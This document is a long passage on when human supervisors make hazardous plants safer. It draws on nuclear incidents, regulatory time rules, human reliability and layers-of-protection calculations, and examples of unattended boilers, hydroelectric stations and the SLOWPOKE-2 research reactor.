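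Harmless errors go unrecorded too, perhaps as often as rescues. If the equipment at Davis-Besse had worked in 1985, pressing the wrong buttons would have been a minor log entry. Nobody can therefore estimate *r* or *h* by counting famous accidents. Even a recorded intervention may be ambiguous, like the manual shutdown at Millstone 2. A fair comparison would also include failures at plants with nobody watching, such as the collapse of the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri.

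Hindsight makes the evidence look clearer than it was to operators at the time. At Three Mile Island, the pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one written procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a leaking valve had kept the pipe near 200°F for some time, and the crew expected it to be hotter after the valve had opened briefly.

The procedure at Davis-Besse required the supervisor to cool the reactor by injecting water and releasing it through the relief valve once both steam generators were dry. He held off, knowing that this cooling method would spill radioactive water inside the containment and close the plant for days. His instruments could not show clearly whether the generators were dry, and the computer display meant to help was out of order. His decision looks better in hindsight because the auxiliary pumps came back in time. If they had not, investigators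 would probably have named his delay as a cause of the accident.

The conclusions also depend on what investigators set out to examine. The NRC team at Davis-Besse did not extensively review the company's management, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists made management central to its account. After Three Mile Island, most of the President's Commission stressed problems with people and organisations. One member, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, objected that this obscured how well the safety equipment had worked.

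Following up ordinary events as well as disasters would provide better evidence. After every trip, an owner could run the same fault on the plant's simulator without the crew's actions and see whether the outcome was better or worse. For a lost feedwater pump, this would take an afternoon. It would be much less useful for an emergency like Daini's, because nobody there had planned to run nine kilometres of cable across the site.

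## When relying on a human supervisor is acceptable

An operator can be a sound safeguard against one fault and useless against another in the same plant. A crew with a day to top up a tank will almost certainly do it, but it may have no chance of catching a water level that reaches its limit in 40 seconds. An owner therefore has to decide fault by fault whether to rely on people. Five conditions cover most of what can go wrong, and the owner can check them before the fault happens:

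| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The operator can see the fault | Introduce it on a simulator without warning and count the crews that notice |
| There is more time than detection, diagnosis and action require | Calculate how long the plant can wait, then time crews doing the whole job |
| The operator has the means, skill and authority to act | Go to the equipment and work it; ask who may order a shutdown |
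| The alarm does not share the part that failed | Trace the alarm's sensor, wiring, power supply and software |
| The plant has a safe state to go to | Show how long it can stay there and what it uses up |

All five conditions must hold for the same fault. The crew at Three Mile Island had a working block valve and more than two hours to use it, but a misleading light kept them from realizing that the relief valve was open.

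*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the example of a crane driver. The driver is already attending to the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop the crane. ONR would therefore accept that the driver can respond in less than the half-hour it normally allows. Relying on a reactor operator is much harder to approve, because the operator has to tell many possible faults apart and stopping the reactor does not stop the decay heat.

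Authority is easy to overlook. An operator who can stop the plant may hesitate because an unnecessary shutdown loses the owner a day's output. When a safety case depends on quick action, ONR wants training to focus on the decision to act, because operators rarely have to make it and it may be expensive. How the owner treated the last operator who shut the plant down needlessly is probably a better guide to authority than the job description.

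### The thirty-minute rule

ONR expects a power reactor's safety systems to work without human help for about 30 minutes. If a fault could cause harm sooner, equipment should start the protection automatically. The designer must then show that operators have enough time for whatever they have to do next.

Suppose a reactor loses a cooling supply and an alarm sounds at once. The crew needs 12 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and choose a remedy, then six minutes to carry it out. Cooling must resume within 45 minutes. Realistically the crew would finish after 18 minutes, but no action before minute 30 can be counted in the safety case. If the crew starts the six-minute remedy at minute 30, it finishes at minute 36, with nine minutes to spare.

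If the valve is in another building, ONR allows at least 30 minutes for diagnosis in the control room, plus time for the telephone call, the walk and the work. With ten minutes for the call and the walk and eight to turn a stiff valve, the job ends at minute 48, which is too late. The designer then has to automate the valve or provide more water.

ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the operator receives a signal that protection is needed, whereas the association of western European nuclear regulators counts them from when the fault occurs. The difference matters for faults that don't set off an alarm right away. If the alarm sounds 20 minutes after the fault, counting from the fault gives the crew only ten minutes to think before the safety case can assume they will act.

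ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle with two purposes, and the figure does not come from measuring operators. The principle makes designers provide safety systems that are large enough, for example with plenty of cooling water. It also keeps the plant from depending on operators just after the event, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand what is happening. ONR considers this the time when they are most likely to make a mistake. The 30 minutes do not restart when new information arrives later, because the crew is already working on the problem by then.

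Operators may still act during the half-hour, but the owner isn't allowed to count on it. They may start a safety system early or repair one that has failed. But ONR doesn't want them to be able to switch off or reduce a working safety system while a protection signal still requires that system to run, as the Three Mile Island crew did with the injection.

The rule applies only to accidents that the designers planned for. Analysts estimating a plant's overall risk may use realistic times instead. For severe accidents, ONR advises considerable caution about any claim of early operator action, because operators have met such events only in exercises and on simulators with limited models. It also warns inspectors that time may not be the strongest influence on operator performance; a crew with a poor procedure can spend an hour without making progress.

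### Minutes from a standard

American engineers can use a scale that gives operators more time for rarer events. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), a standard from the American Nuclear Society known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets the minimum times a designer must allow. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, reproduce its figures, where *n* is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch:

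| How often the event occurs | Minutes for diagnosis | Minutes for action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| More rarely, down to once in a million years | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

The times are based on measurements from training simulators and are long enough to cover 95 percent of responses. A job with ten manipulations after a very rare event needs 35 minutes, so the scale sometimes requires more time than the flat rule.

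Lee and colleagues, who work for a South Korean engineering company, think the flat 30 minutes is too pessimistic for common events. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that takes water out of the primary circuit. Analysts of several Korean reactors assume that nobody acts for 30 minutes, so the calculated leak is large. For the American design those reactors are based on, the NRC allowed the owner to assume that operators could act after 10 minutes. The American analysts also put the break in a rarer class of events, for which the standard would require 14 minutes.

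Assuming that the crew responds sooner makes the calculated accident milder without changing anything in the plant. If the crew really is that fast, the new figure is more accurate. But the 30-minute assumption was also meant to make designers provide larger safety systems, and an owner who shortens it gives up some of that margin. Lee and colleagues accept that someone must first verify that the standard suits the Korean plants.

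The standard has had critics in the United States too. In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised the NRC against adopting it because the technical basis was not available for review, and the committee still had the same concern five years later, according to its *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how owners should validate and track the times they claim. ANS reaffirmed it in its 2024 review.

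### Time on paper and time in the plant

In the 1990s some American plant owners began relying on operators to do work that equipment was supposed to do. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned them against this and described what had gone wrong at two plants.

At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, emergency pumps first take water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs dry, the crew has to switch the pumps to recirculate water that has already been through the reactor. The NRC had approved an arrangement that combined automatic valve movements with more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the owner rewrote the procedure, assuming the crew would have 11.3 minutes after a small pipe break. If the new version still needed ten manipulations, the ANS standard would set aside 13 to 15 minutes for the manipulations alone after all but the most common events.

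The NRC objected that the owner had too little evidence for the shorter time in the worst case, when an important valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so no crew had done a timed drill of it. The owner's analysis also left out plausible operator errors.

At Prairie Island in Minnesota, the owner found that an emergency intake pipe could not deliver enough cooling water after an earthquake. The proposed remedy was for operators to shut off less important users of the water. The owner assumed they would have time to do this because a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would survive for at least an hour. The crew may have been capable of closing the valves, but they would have the hour they needed only if the canal survived.

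When an owner proposes to rely on a person in place of a machine, the NRC's reviewers ask what the operator must do, which route they will take and whether heat, steam or radiation could stop them. They check the procedure, the training, any helpers and tools, and the instruments that show whether the action is needed and has worked. They ask how long the operator would need to recover from a mistake and how much the action affects the plant's risk. For manual work during fires, NRC guidance calls for timed demonstrations in which people carry out as much of the job as possible.

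A crew that succeeds once may still fail one time in five, so a single demonstration shows only that the job is feasible. The fire guidance therefore also requires reliability, which takes more evidence to show.

In most substitutions of this kind, the NRC expects the operator to be a stopgap until the owner repairs the automatic equipment.

### Three days without an operator

If the grace period is long enough, the person who acts does not need to have been watching the plant. The best-known example is the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor that first entered commercial service in 2018. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, the reactor's designers intended its safety systems to work for 72 hours after an accident begins, without operators or outside support. These passive systems have no pumps, but a few valves must still move, driven by batteries, compressed air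 or the flow of water.

Westinghouse's *AP1000 Plant Passive Safety Systems and Timeline for Station Blackout* describes what should happen if the plant loses its grid connection and its standby generators fail to start:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | The control rods go in and stop the chain reaction |
| 2 minutes | Falling water in the steam generators starts the passive cooling, which moves heat into a large tank inside the containment |
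| 2 hours | Decay heat has fallen to 1 percent of full power |
| 5 hours | The tank begins to boil, and its steam condenses on the steel containment wall and drains back |
| 6 hours | Valves open, and water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside of the steel |
| 36 hours | The reactor reaches what Westinghouse calls safe shutdown |
| After 72 hours | Operators start small generators and pump more water to the roof |

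The plant isn't quite in a safe state at 36 hours, because someone must eventually refill the roof tank. But that job is easy to plan for, because the crew knows three days ahead that it will have to move water. By the time the water is needed, decay heat has fallen to about a third of one percent of full power. A team from another site could do the work. Even the improvised repair at Fukushima Daini would have fitted within 72 hours.

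The NRC's task force on the Fukushima accidents recommended that the agency finish approving the AP1000 and a similar design "without delay" (quoted in Oriani, 2012). The task force pointed out that both could cool the core, the containment and the used fuel for 72 hours with no operator action.

The NRC's reviewers were more cautious about the 72-hour figure. Gravity and small differences in density push water with much less force than a pump does, so a valve that needs the flow to open it might stick. Engineers also had little operating experience with such systems. Tests reduced these doubts but did not remove them, so the NRC keeps some oversight of the plant's ordinary pumps and diesel generators, which normally act before the passive systems are needed.

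In a 2008 policy statement quoted by its staff, the NRC also encouraged designers of advanced reactors to simplify safety systems so that operators have less to do. Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat (2020), in *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors*, expect that human tasks may become a secondary check in very small reactors with passive safety. Such a plant could meet the time condition with no one on watch, but a US owner who wanted to run it without an operator would also have to meet the legal criteria in the NRC's new rule.

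### How the chance of error depends on time

The thirty-minute rule treats a crew as unavailable until minute 30 and available from then on. Human reliability analysis instead estimates the probability that someone will fail at a task, which falls gradually as the available time increases.

The classic method comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). As an NRC training course describes it, an analyst splits a job into steps, such as noticing an alarm, reading a gauge and turning a switch, and looks up an error probability for each step in tables. The analyst then raises these figures for stress or inexperience, adjusts them where one error makes another more likely, and adds up the probabilities of all the ways the job can fail.

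To bring in time, the analyst compares the time a job requires with the time available. In one of the course's examples, a series of tasks takes 197.5 minutes and the core would be damaged after six hours, so the crew has about 1.8 times as long as it needs. A simplified method called SPAR-H, whose probabilities derive from Swain's, converts such comparisons into multipliers. It starts from a 1 in 100 chance of a wrong diagnosis and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong action. For a diagnosis, time then has this effect:

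| Time available | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Too little | Certain |
| Barely enough | 1 in 10 |
| Normal | 1 in 100 |
| Extra | 1 in 1,000 |
| Far more than enough | As low as 1 in 10,000 |

Other conditions multiply the result. The course works through an attempt to restore a plant's cooling water, with just enough time (a factor of 10), high stress (2) and a very complex job (5). The diagnosis is simple enough to ignore, so the analyst starts from the figure for an action:

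0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 0.1

A task that people normally get wrong once in a thousand attempts now fails one time in ten.

Missing or misleading instruments multiply the chance of error by 50, so a diagnosis that would normally fail once in a hundred times fails half the time. Extra time reduces the calculated chance to 1 in 20. That is probably too low, because the method applies the same reduction to a misled crew as to a well-informed one, and someone who is sure that a valve is shut has no reason to use the extra time to check it.

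One error also tends to make another more likely. In another of the course's examples, an operator can stop a leak by closing either of two valves, and has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to close the first. The example gives a one in two chance that an operator who fails to close the first will also fail to close the second, so both errors happen once in 200 times. If the errors were independent and equally likely, both would happen once in 10,000 times. Dependence is stronger when the same crew does both jobs close together in time, in the same place and without any new cue. For the same reason, a supervisor who has watched an operator reach a wrong diagnosis is a weak check on it.

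None of these figures is precise. Swain's data came from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, and expert judgement filled the gaps. Analysts can now choose from more than 50 methods. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes another, developed by NRC staff. According to the NRC course, average performance is between 1 error in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and people applying for approval are tempted to claim lower, unrealistic figures.

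People are usually less reliable than equipment, but that alone does not justify automating their work. In 1982 NRC staff considered requiring more automatic safety actions. The NRC's *Item B-17* records that they assumed practised operators would fail once in 100 times during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 times later, and automatic controls once in 10,000 times. They estimated that new rules would cost $72 million across 143 plants. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, because better training, simulators and procedures had by then dealt with the concern.

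### Adding up the layers

An operator is usually one of several protections, so an owner also needs to know how much the operator adds to the rest. Chemical engineers estimate this with layers-of-protection analysis. They start with how often a fault occurs and multiply that by the probability that each layer fails to stop it. A layer counts only if it could prevent the accident by itself and does not depend on anything else that has failed. Engineers commonly assume that an operator fails to respond properly to an alarm 1 time in 10, and they give the operator no credit if there is too little time to respond.

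The figures in this example are illustrative. A fault occurs 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to deal with it 1 time in 10, and the automatic trip fails 1 time in 100:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

The operator reduces the accident rate from one in 1,000 years to one in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that half of the trip's failures come from a sensor that also drives the operator's alarm. When that sensor fails, the trip does not act and the operator hears nothing. The 1 in 100 therefore splits into two equal parts. In the half caused by the sensor, the operator always fails. In the other half, the operator still fails 1 time in 10:

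0.1 × (0.005 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.1) = 0.00055 accidents a year

The accident rate is 5.5 times higher, at about one accident every 1,800 years. The operator now prevents fewer than half of the accidents that would otherwise happen, although the crew is as skilled as before.

Training the operator barely helps. Even a perfect operator would reduce the rate only to one accident in 2,000 years, because the alarm doesn't sound when the sensor it shares with the trip fails. Giving the alarm its own sensor would bring the rate back to about one in 10,000 years. Even if only a tenth of the trip's failures come from the shared sensor, the accident rate nearly doubles.

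In the worst case, the shared sensor causes the fault, like the level sensor in the Trojan simulator run. If the alarm uses the same reading as the control loop, an analyst should not count the operator as protection against that fault, and if the trip uses it too, nothing is left to stop the accident. An operator who has misunderstood the plant and started the trouble is unlikely to notice it, so the analyst should not count that person as an independent layer either.

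### When a supervisor does net harm

Operators can cause accidents as well as prevent them, but the layers calculation leaves out the accidents they cause. The IAEA's design requirements, which ONR quotes, call for an assessment of whether an operator could make an event worse. The NRC raised the same concern about Prairie Island, where an operator sent to shut off unimportant cooling lines might have shut off an important one.

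The comparison of rescued and spoiled emergencies in the accident cases left out mistakes that people make while the plant is running well. Counting by the year includes them. Let *f* be the number of faults a year that need a person, *p* the probability that the person fails to deal with one, and *q* the number of harmful interventions a year. If a harmful intervention is as serious as an unhandled fault, a supervisor makes the plant safer only if

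*f* × (1 − *p*) > *q*

The left side is the number of accidents the supervisor prevents, and the right side is the number the supervisor causes. Here are two invented plants:

| | Older plant | Improved plant |
|---|---|---|
| Faults needing a person, *f* | 0.1 a year | 0.01 a year |
| Chance the supervisor fails, *p* | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful interventions, *q* | 0.01 a year | 0.01 a year |
| Accidents prevented | 0.09 a year | 0.005 a year |
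| Accidents caused | 0.01 a year | 0.01 a year |
| Total with a supervisor | 0.02 a year | 0.015 a year |
| Total without one | 0.1 a year | 0.01 a year |

In the older plant, the supervisor prevents nine accidents for every one they cause. In the improved plant, faults are ten times rarer, and the supervisor is worse at catching them because people check dependable machines less carefully. As a result, the supervisor causes twice as many accidents as they prevent.

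The improved plant would have fewer accidents with nobody at the controls. Its owner could easily miss this, because even with a supervisor the plant has fewer accidents than the older one, so the arrangement appears to be working.

The result depends heavily on *q* staying the same while the equipment improves. That is plausible if most harmful interventions happen during tests and maintenance or in response to false alarms, which continue however good the automation is. If they happen mainly during real faults, they should become rarer as faults do. With *q* at 0.001 instead of 0.01, the supervisor of the improved plant prevents five accidents for each one they cause.

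Besides limiting what the supervisor can switch off, an owner can reduce *q* by letting the supervisor do only one thing unaided, such as trip the plant, provided that a trip leads to a safe state. Better displays and practice reduce *p*, but in the improved plant even a supervisor who never missed a fault would do only as much good as harm.

A supervisor may also be worth having even when *q* is the larger number, if most harmful interventions only stop production while the faults that need a person would destroy the plant. The owner should then multiply each number by the damage involved. Few owners know these quantities well, but a rough calculation at least shows which one they need to measure.

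### Supervision as a trial

New equipment, like the older plant in the table, has many faults that its designers did not expect, and dealing with them keeps its operators in practice. That is a good reason to supervise it at first. The owner should decide beforehand what evidence would end the supervision. Otherwise supervision may continue out of habit or stop when money is short.

Such exit criteria need a numerical threshold. If the automation fails in a fraction *x* of trials, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5 percent, a run of *n* successes is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than *x*. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *x* shows that after *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

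| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A single failure raises the last figure to about 47,000.

When the automation's failure rate is estimated from experience, a trial is a fault that the automation has to handle, not a day of normal running. A fleet of 100 plants that each have one such fault every ten years would produce ten trials a year. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from experience alone would take 30,000 trials, or 3,000 years.

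Owners therefore need other evidence. A simulator can run 30,000 faults quickly, but it includes only faults that someone thought of, and running one of them 30,000 times is hardly more informative than running it once. Engineers can also test layers of protection separately. It takes only 300 trials per layer to show that each of two layers fails less than once in 100 times, and together they fail less than about once in 10,000 times. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent, and a shared sensor would invalidate it, as it did for the alarm and the trip.

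A human supervisor makes the automation's reliability harder to judge, because when an operator takes over, nobody finds out what the automation would have done. Suppose a plant has 1,000 faults during its trial. The operators take over in 40, and the automation handles the other 960 without a failure. The automation's failure rate appears to be below 0.3 percent if the owner counts the 40 takeovers as successes, but about 4 percent if the owner counts them as failures.

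Leaving out the 40 cases does not solve the problem. The result is again about 0.3 percent, but it now describes only the faults that operators left to the automation. Operators presumably stepped in when the automation seemed to be doing badly, so the omitted cases are the ones the owner most needs to know about.

The best remedy is to replay each takeover on a simulator, as an owner could do after any trip. If the automation would have failed in two of the 40 cases, the estimated failure rate is 0.2 percent, and the owner can be 95 percent confident that it is below about 0.6 percent. The owner would also have two specific faults to fix. Replays depend on a good record, and operators have to log small corrections as well as full takeovers, because a crew that slightly adjusts a valve every night may be preventing a fault that never appears in the statistics.

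Operators can also let the automation continue until it reaches a set limit and intervene only then. This produces cleaner evidence, but it is defensible only if an independent trip would stop the plant in time. Without such a trip, operators need to step in early, which makes the trial less informative.

The trial should also measure the supervisors. An owner can estimate *p* by planting faults in a simulator without telling the crew when to expect them. Replays that show operators interrupting a successful recovery help to estimate *q*. Without both figures, the owner may know that the automation fails once in 1,000 times but not whether the supervisor improves on that.

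Any important change to the plant should restart at least part of the count of successes, because thousands of successes with one version of a control program are weak evidence about the next. The owner also needs criteria for bringing supervision back, such as a kind of failure that the trial never included. Operators who have left the control room will have lost some of their skill by then, so the owner has to keep a few people in training or be able to shut the plant down until a new crew is ready.

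## Plants that run with nobody watching

Many owners have already ended continuous supervision. Factory boilers make steam for up to three days between visits, hydroelectric stations run with the building locked, and a small Canadian research reactor can operate for a day with no one at the controls. What took over the operator's work depends largely on what makes each plant safe.

### Four means of safety

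In their 2021 paper on advanced reactors, the NRC staff arranged the means of safety in an order:

| Means | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | The materials and design limit the hazard itself | Very little, within the conditions the designer considered |
| Passive | Natural forces or stored energy do the work | Parts wear out, or someone leaves a valve in the wrong position |
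| Automated | Powered equipment detects the trouble and acts | Human error, design faults or loss of power |
| Manual | A person makes the safety system do its job | Human error, and the limits of what a person can do |

Each step down the list depends more on people because it adds something they must get right. People can't switch off an inherent property. A passive cooling system has pipes and valves, so a maintenance crew can disable it by mistake. Automated protection also needs sensors, logic and electricity, which people must design and test. It doesn't change how the hazard behaves, so if it fails, the hazard develops unchecked. With manual protection, somebody must also act correctly and in time. The staff therefore expect to examine the human side of an application more closely the further down the list its safety case goes.

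The order is a guide to how much a plant needs people, but not to whether they have to watch it. Boilers and hydroelectric turbines, by far the most common unattended plants, rely mainly on automated protection, which is third on the list.

### Steam boilers

A typical factory boiler burns gas or oil inside a steel tube surrounded by water. If the water falls below the top of the tube, the metal overheats and can fail. If it does, the hot water flashes into steam with enough force to wreck the building. For this reason, owners used to employ an attendant to watch the water gauge.

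European rules let a boiler's owner replace the continuous watch with periodic checks. Germany's technical rule TRD 604 set two intervals, 24 and 72 hours, which became customary in the industry, and European boiler standards set similar requirements for the equipment. The boiler must have two low-water limiters, independent of each other and of the loop that normally controls the level, and either one can shut off the burner. A separate limiter shuts it off if the pressure gets too high, and a spring-loaded safety valve releases steam if that limiter fails. The 72-hour interval typically requires more equipment, such as instruments that continuously check water quality, which an attendant would otherwise test by taking samples by hand.

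The limiters also have to test themselves. A common type is an electrode that hangs in the water and passes a small current through it. When the level drops below the tip, the current stops and the burner goes out. A broken wire also stops the current, so it shuts the boiler down safely. Dirt on the insulation is more dangerous, because it can carry the current even when the electrode is dry. The limiter therefore monitors its own insulation and regularly simulates low water to confirm that its switches would open.

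After a limiter trips, the burner locks out and cannot restart until someone has come to the boiler, found the cause and reset the limiter by hand. Without this rule, the controls might relight a burner under a damaged tube, or trip and restart all night while a leak grew worse.

At each visit, the attendant compares the water gauge with the display, looks for leaks and tests the protection. Some boilers have a timer that shuts off the burner unless the attendant presses a button when the check is due. The checks matter because a limiter can fail without any outward sign. Suppose a limiter develops a hidden fault once in 20 years on average, and someone tests it at regular intervals. The fault will last for half an interval on average before the test reveals it:

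| Time between tests | Chance that the limiter is out of action at a given moment |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 in 14,600 |
| 72 hours | 1 in 4,900 |
| 1 year | 1 in 40 |

The failure rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that the test reveals every fault. A second limiter makes a complete loss of protection much rarer, unless the same dirt or wiring mistake disables both. A few minutes of testing can reveal a limiter fault that an attendant would never find by watching the gauge all night.

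Gas and oil boilers are suited to running unattended because closing the fuel valve stops the heat. A bed of burning coal keeps heating the water after a trip, much as decay heat does in a reactor. The designer of a coal-fired boiler has to provide a way to remove that heat before the boiler can be left unattended.

### Hydroelectric stations

A remote dispatcher controls production at an unstaffed hydroelectric station but doesn't protect the machinery, because many faults would wreck it before anyone could respond to an alarm.

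If the connection to the grid opens at full load, for example, the generator loses its load while the water keeps pushing the turbine, which speeds up within seconds. A speed governor closes the vanes that admit the water, slowly enough that the pressure doesn't burst the supply pipe. If the governor fails, a separate overspeed switch closes a valve or an intake gate, which in many stations drops under its own weight. Other devices stop the turbine when a bearing overheats, the oil pressure falls or the generator's windings develop a fault.

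After a serious fault, a lock-out relay usually keeps the turbine stopped until a technician resets it at the station. The dispatcher can restart the turbine remotely only if the cause was minor. As with the boiler, the automation can stop the machine, but a person must judge whether it is fit to run again.

Automatic sequences, protective relays and a travelling maintenance crew have replaced the on-site operator. This works for the turbine because the turbine is safe once water stops turning it, but the dam needs separate protection because the river keeps flowing.

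### The SLOWPOKE-2 reactor

Canada's SLOWPOKE-2 research reactor relies on inherent safety, which is at the top of the NRC's list. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), then the government's reactor developer, designed it as a cheap source of neutrons for universities, which use it mainly to identify the elements in a sample. *LEU-Fuelled SLOWPOKE-2 Research Reactors*, by Kennedy, St. Pierre and colleagues, describes a core 22 centimetres across and about 23 high, deep in a pool of water. The core produces at most 20 kilowatts of heat, about as much as a household boiler, and the water circulates by natural convection, without a pump.

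The design strictly limits how far the controls can push the chain reaction. In a steadily running reactor, each generation of neutrons is as large as the one before. If *k* is the ratio of one generation to the previous one, engineers in Canada express the departure from a steady state, or reactivity, in units called mk:

reactivity = 1,000 × (*k* − 1) / *k*

At a reactivity of 4 mk, 1,000 neutrons lead to about 1,004 in the next generation. For most of the reactor's history, 4 mk was the limit on its excess reactivity, the amount available with the control rod fully withdrawn.

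The limit is so low because less than 1 percent of the neutrons emerge seconds after an atom splits, while the rest emerge instantly. While the excess reactivity is smaller than the share of late neutrons, the chain reaction cannot grow without them, so the power takes seconds or minutes to rise. Beyond that point the reactor is prompt critical, and its power can multiply in a fraction of a second. *A New Safety Principle for the SLOWPOKE Reactor* (Yue, Polugari and colleagues, 2012) lists staying below prompt critical among the original safety principles.

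The rise in power then limits itself. As the water in the core heats up, it expands and becomes worse at slowing neutrons down. Slow neutrons sustain the reaction, so the reaction weakens, and steam bubbles weaken it further. Engineers tested this by deliberately adding reactivity and letting the power climb:

| Reactivity added | Peak power | Highest water temperature | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
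| 4.3 mk | About 80 kW | Not reported | Kennedy and colleagues |
| 6.48 mk | 124 kW | 91.6°C | Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission |
| 6.8 mk | 180 kW | 95°C | Yue and colleagues |

The first row shows the largest addition the designers considered credible, after which the power took about two minutes to level off. The two larger additions were at least 50% larger than that. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses the reactor, explains in its *Response to Commission Request for Information* (2023) that the power rises, levels off and falls, and the cycle starts again as the core cools. Someone still has to end the cycle, but it isn't urgent.

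*Small Reactor Operating Mode*, a paper by the AECL engineer Snell in the IAEA's *Small reactors with simplified design* (1997), concludes that the reactor needs no engineered shutdown system, so its users can leave it unattended for up to 24 hours. If the control rod's motor loses power, the rod falls into the core and stops the reactor. Operators can also stop it by inserting cadmium capsules by hand, which each of them must practise every year. But the same rod normally controls the power, so it isn't independent protection. That would be unacceptable in most reactors, but in this one the heating of the water limits the power even if the rod stays out.

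The same reasoning applies to the control software. In 2001 a naval officer at the Royal Military College in Ontario replaced the reactor's analogue controls with a digital system written as part of a master's degree, according to the Royal Military College of Canada's *Canada & SLOWPOKE*. A programming mistake in this reactor could do little worse than withdraw the rod, and engineers had already tested what happens then. Trask (2012), in *Challenges for Remote Monitoring and Control of Small Reactors*, notes that SLOWPOKE-2's safety does not depend on programmable electronics. A remote power reactor would rely on such electronics for control and communication, and they would need protection against cyberattack.

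### From 4 hours to 24

The Canadian regulator extended the permitted unattended period from 4 hours to 18 and then to 24. During that time somebody monitors the reactor from elsewhere, so Kennedy and colleagues call it "remotely attended". That person is usually a chemist or physicist who uses the reactor for research. An older AECL paper, *Small Canadian Reactors for Heat, Electricity, Research and Isotopes*, explains that users could qualify as operators without formal training in reactor technology, although they needed training in radiation protection. They had no access to the core.

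At full power, the reactor would not run much longer than a day anyway. Warming and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, both use up some of the 4 mk of reactivity. Starting cold, the reactor could run at 20 kilowatts for 16 hours on the original fuel and 24 hours on the newer, less enriched fuel. At half power the newer fuel can last five days, so someone has to come and check only because the licence requires it.

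The reactors have a good safety record. The Saskatchewan Research Council reported no incidents with its SLOWPOKE-2 in 35 years. The reactor ran for a little over 19,000 hours in that time, or about an hour and a half a day, so the record is weak evidence about rare faults. The tests are more convincing, because engineers deliberately created the worst credible control fault.

Inherent safety still has to be measured, because calculations alone can be wrong. Soon after the Royal Military College started its reactor in 1985, the first with the newer fuel, staff noticed from the movement of the control rod that warming the cold core strengthened the reaction instead of weakening it. Measurements showed that the effect reversed at 33°C. The designers' simulations had not been accurate enough to predict this behaviour. The effect did no harm, since tests of both fuels showed the power levelling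 off.

People could also defeat the design by adding too much reactivity. The core's excess reactivity falls as the fuel burns, so every two or three years a maintenance team restores it by adding a beryllium plate, which reflects neutrons back into the core. Only one team in Canada has a licence for this work, according to CNL (2021), the national laboratory that took over from AECL. Users also place samples beside the core, and a sample containing uranium adds reactivity. The safety analysis allows up to 100 milligrams of uranium-235, though 500 milligrams added only 0.17 mk in a test. In 2023 an outside commenter pointed out that the 100-milligram limit was missing from the official list of operating limits, and CNSC staff agreed to add it.

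In the same year, the regulator renewed the college's licence for 20 years. CNSC's *Record of Decision* (2023) also raises the limit on excess reactivity to 4.3 mk, about a third below the 6.48 mk that the tests had shown to be safe.

CNL calls SLOWPOKE the only reactor in the world that regulators consider safe enough to license for unattended operation. CNL is the successor to the reactor's designer and has an interest in the claim, but NRC staff looked for an autonomous power reactor and found none, which supports it. They turned instead to SLOWPOKE-2, which they said provided a limited degree of operating experience.

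### Why a large reactor cannot copy it

The experience is limited mainly because of heat. When SLOWPOKE-2 stops after running at full power, its decay heat is around 1,200 watts at first and soon falls to about 200. The Royal Military College's pit is 6 metres deep and 2.5 metres across, and can hold about 29 tonnes of water. Even if no heat escaped, 200 watts would warm that much water by about a seventh of a degree a day. A power reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need 150,000 such pools for the water to warm as slowly.

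A power reactor also needs far more reactivity. Its fuel has to last a year or longer, and the core must start with enough reactivity to make up for the fuel it will burn and the xenon it will produce. Control rods and other neutron absorbers offset the surplus. If they failed, the reactor could go well past prompt critical, so it needs a reliable and independent way to shut down.

SLOWPOKE's own designers faced this problem when they tried to make it run longer, for months. Yue and colleagues proposed raising the excess reactivity from 4 to 6 mk. Their new safety principles would have allowed the total excess to pass the prompt-critical threshold, provided that each control absorber was worth less than that threshold and the motors could withdraw the absorbers only slowly. Safety would then have depended partly on motor speed, whereas the original design is safe however quickly the rod comes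 out.

AECL also designed the SES-10, a 10-megawatt version for heating buildings. It kept several passive features, including a pool that would lose its decay heat through the concrete wall into the ground. But its higher power meant it needed an engineered shutdown. Snell describes two independent systems that worked on different principles, one with its own instruments and the other with devices in the fuel bundles that responded to temperature alone.

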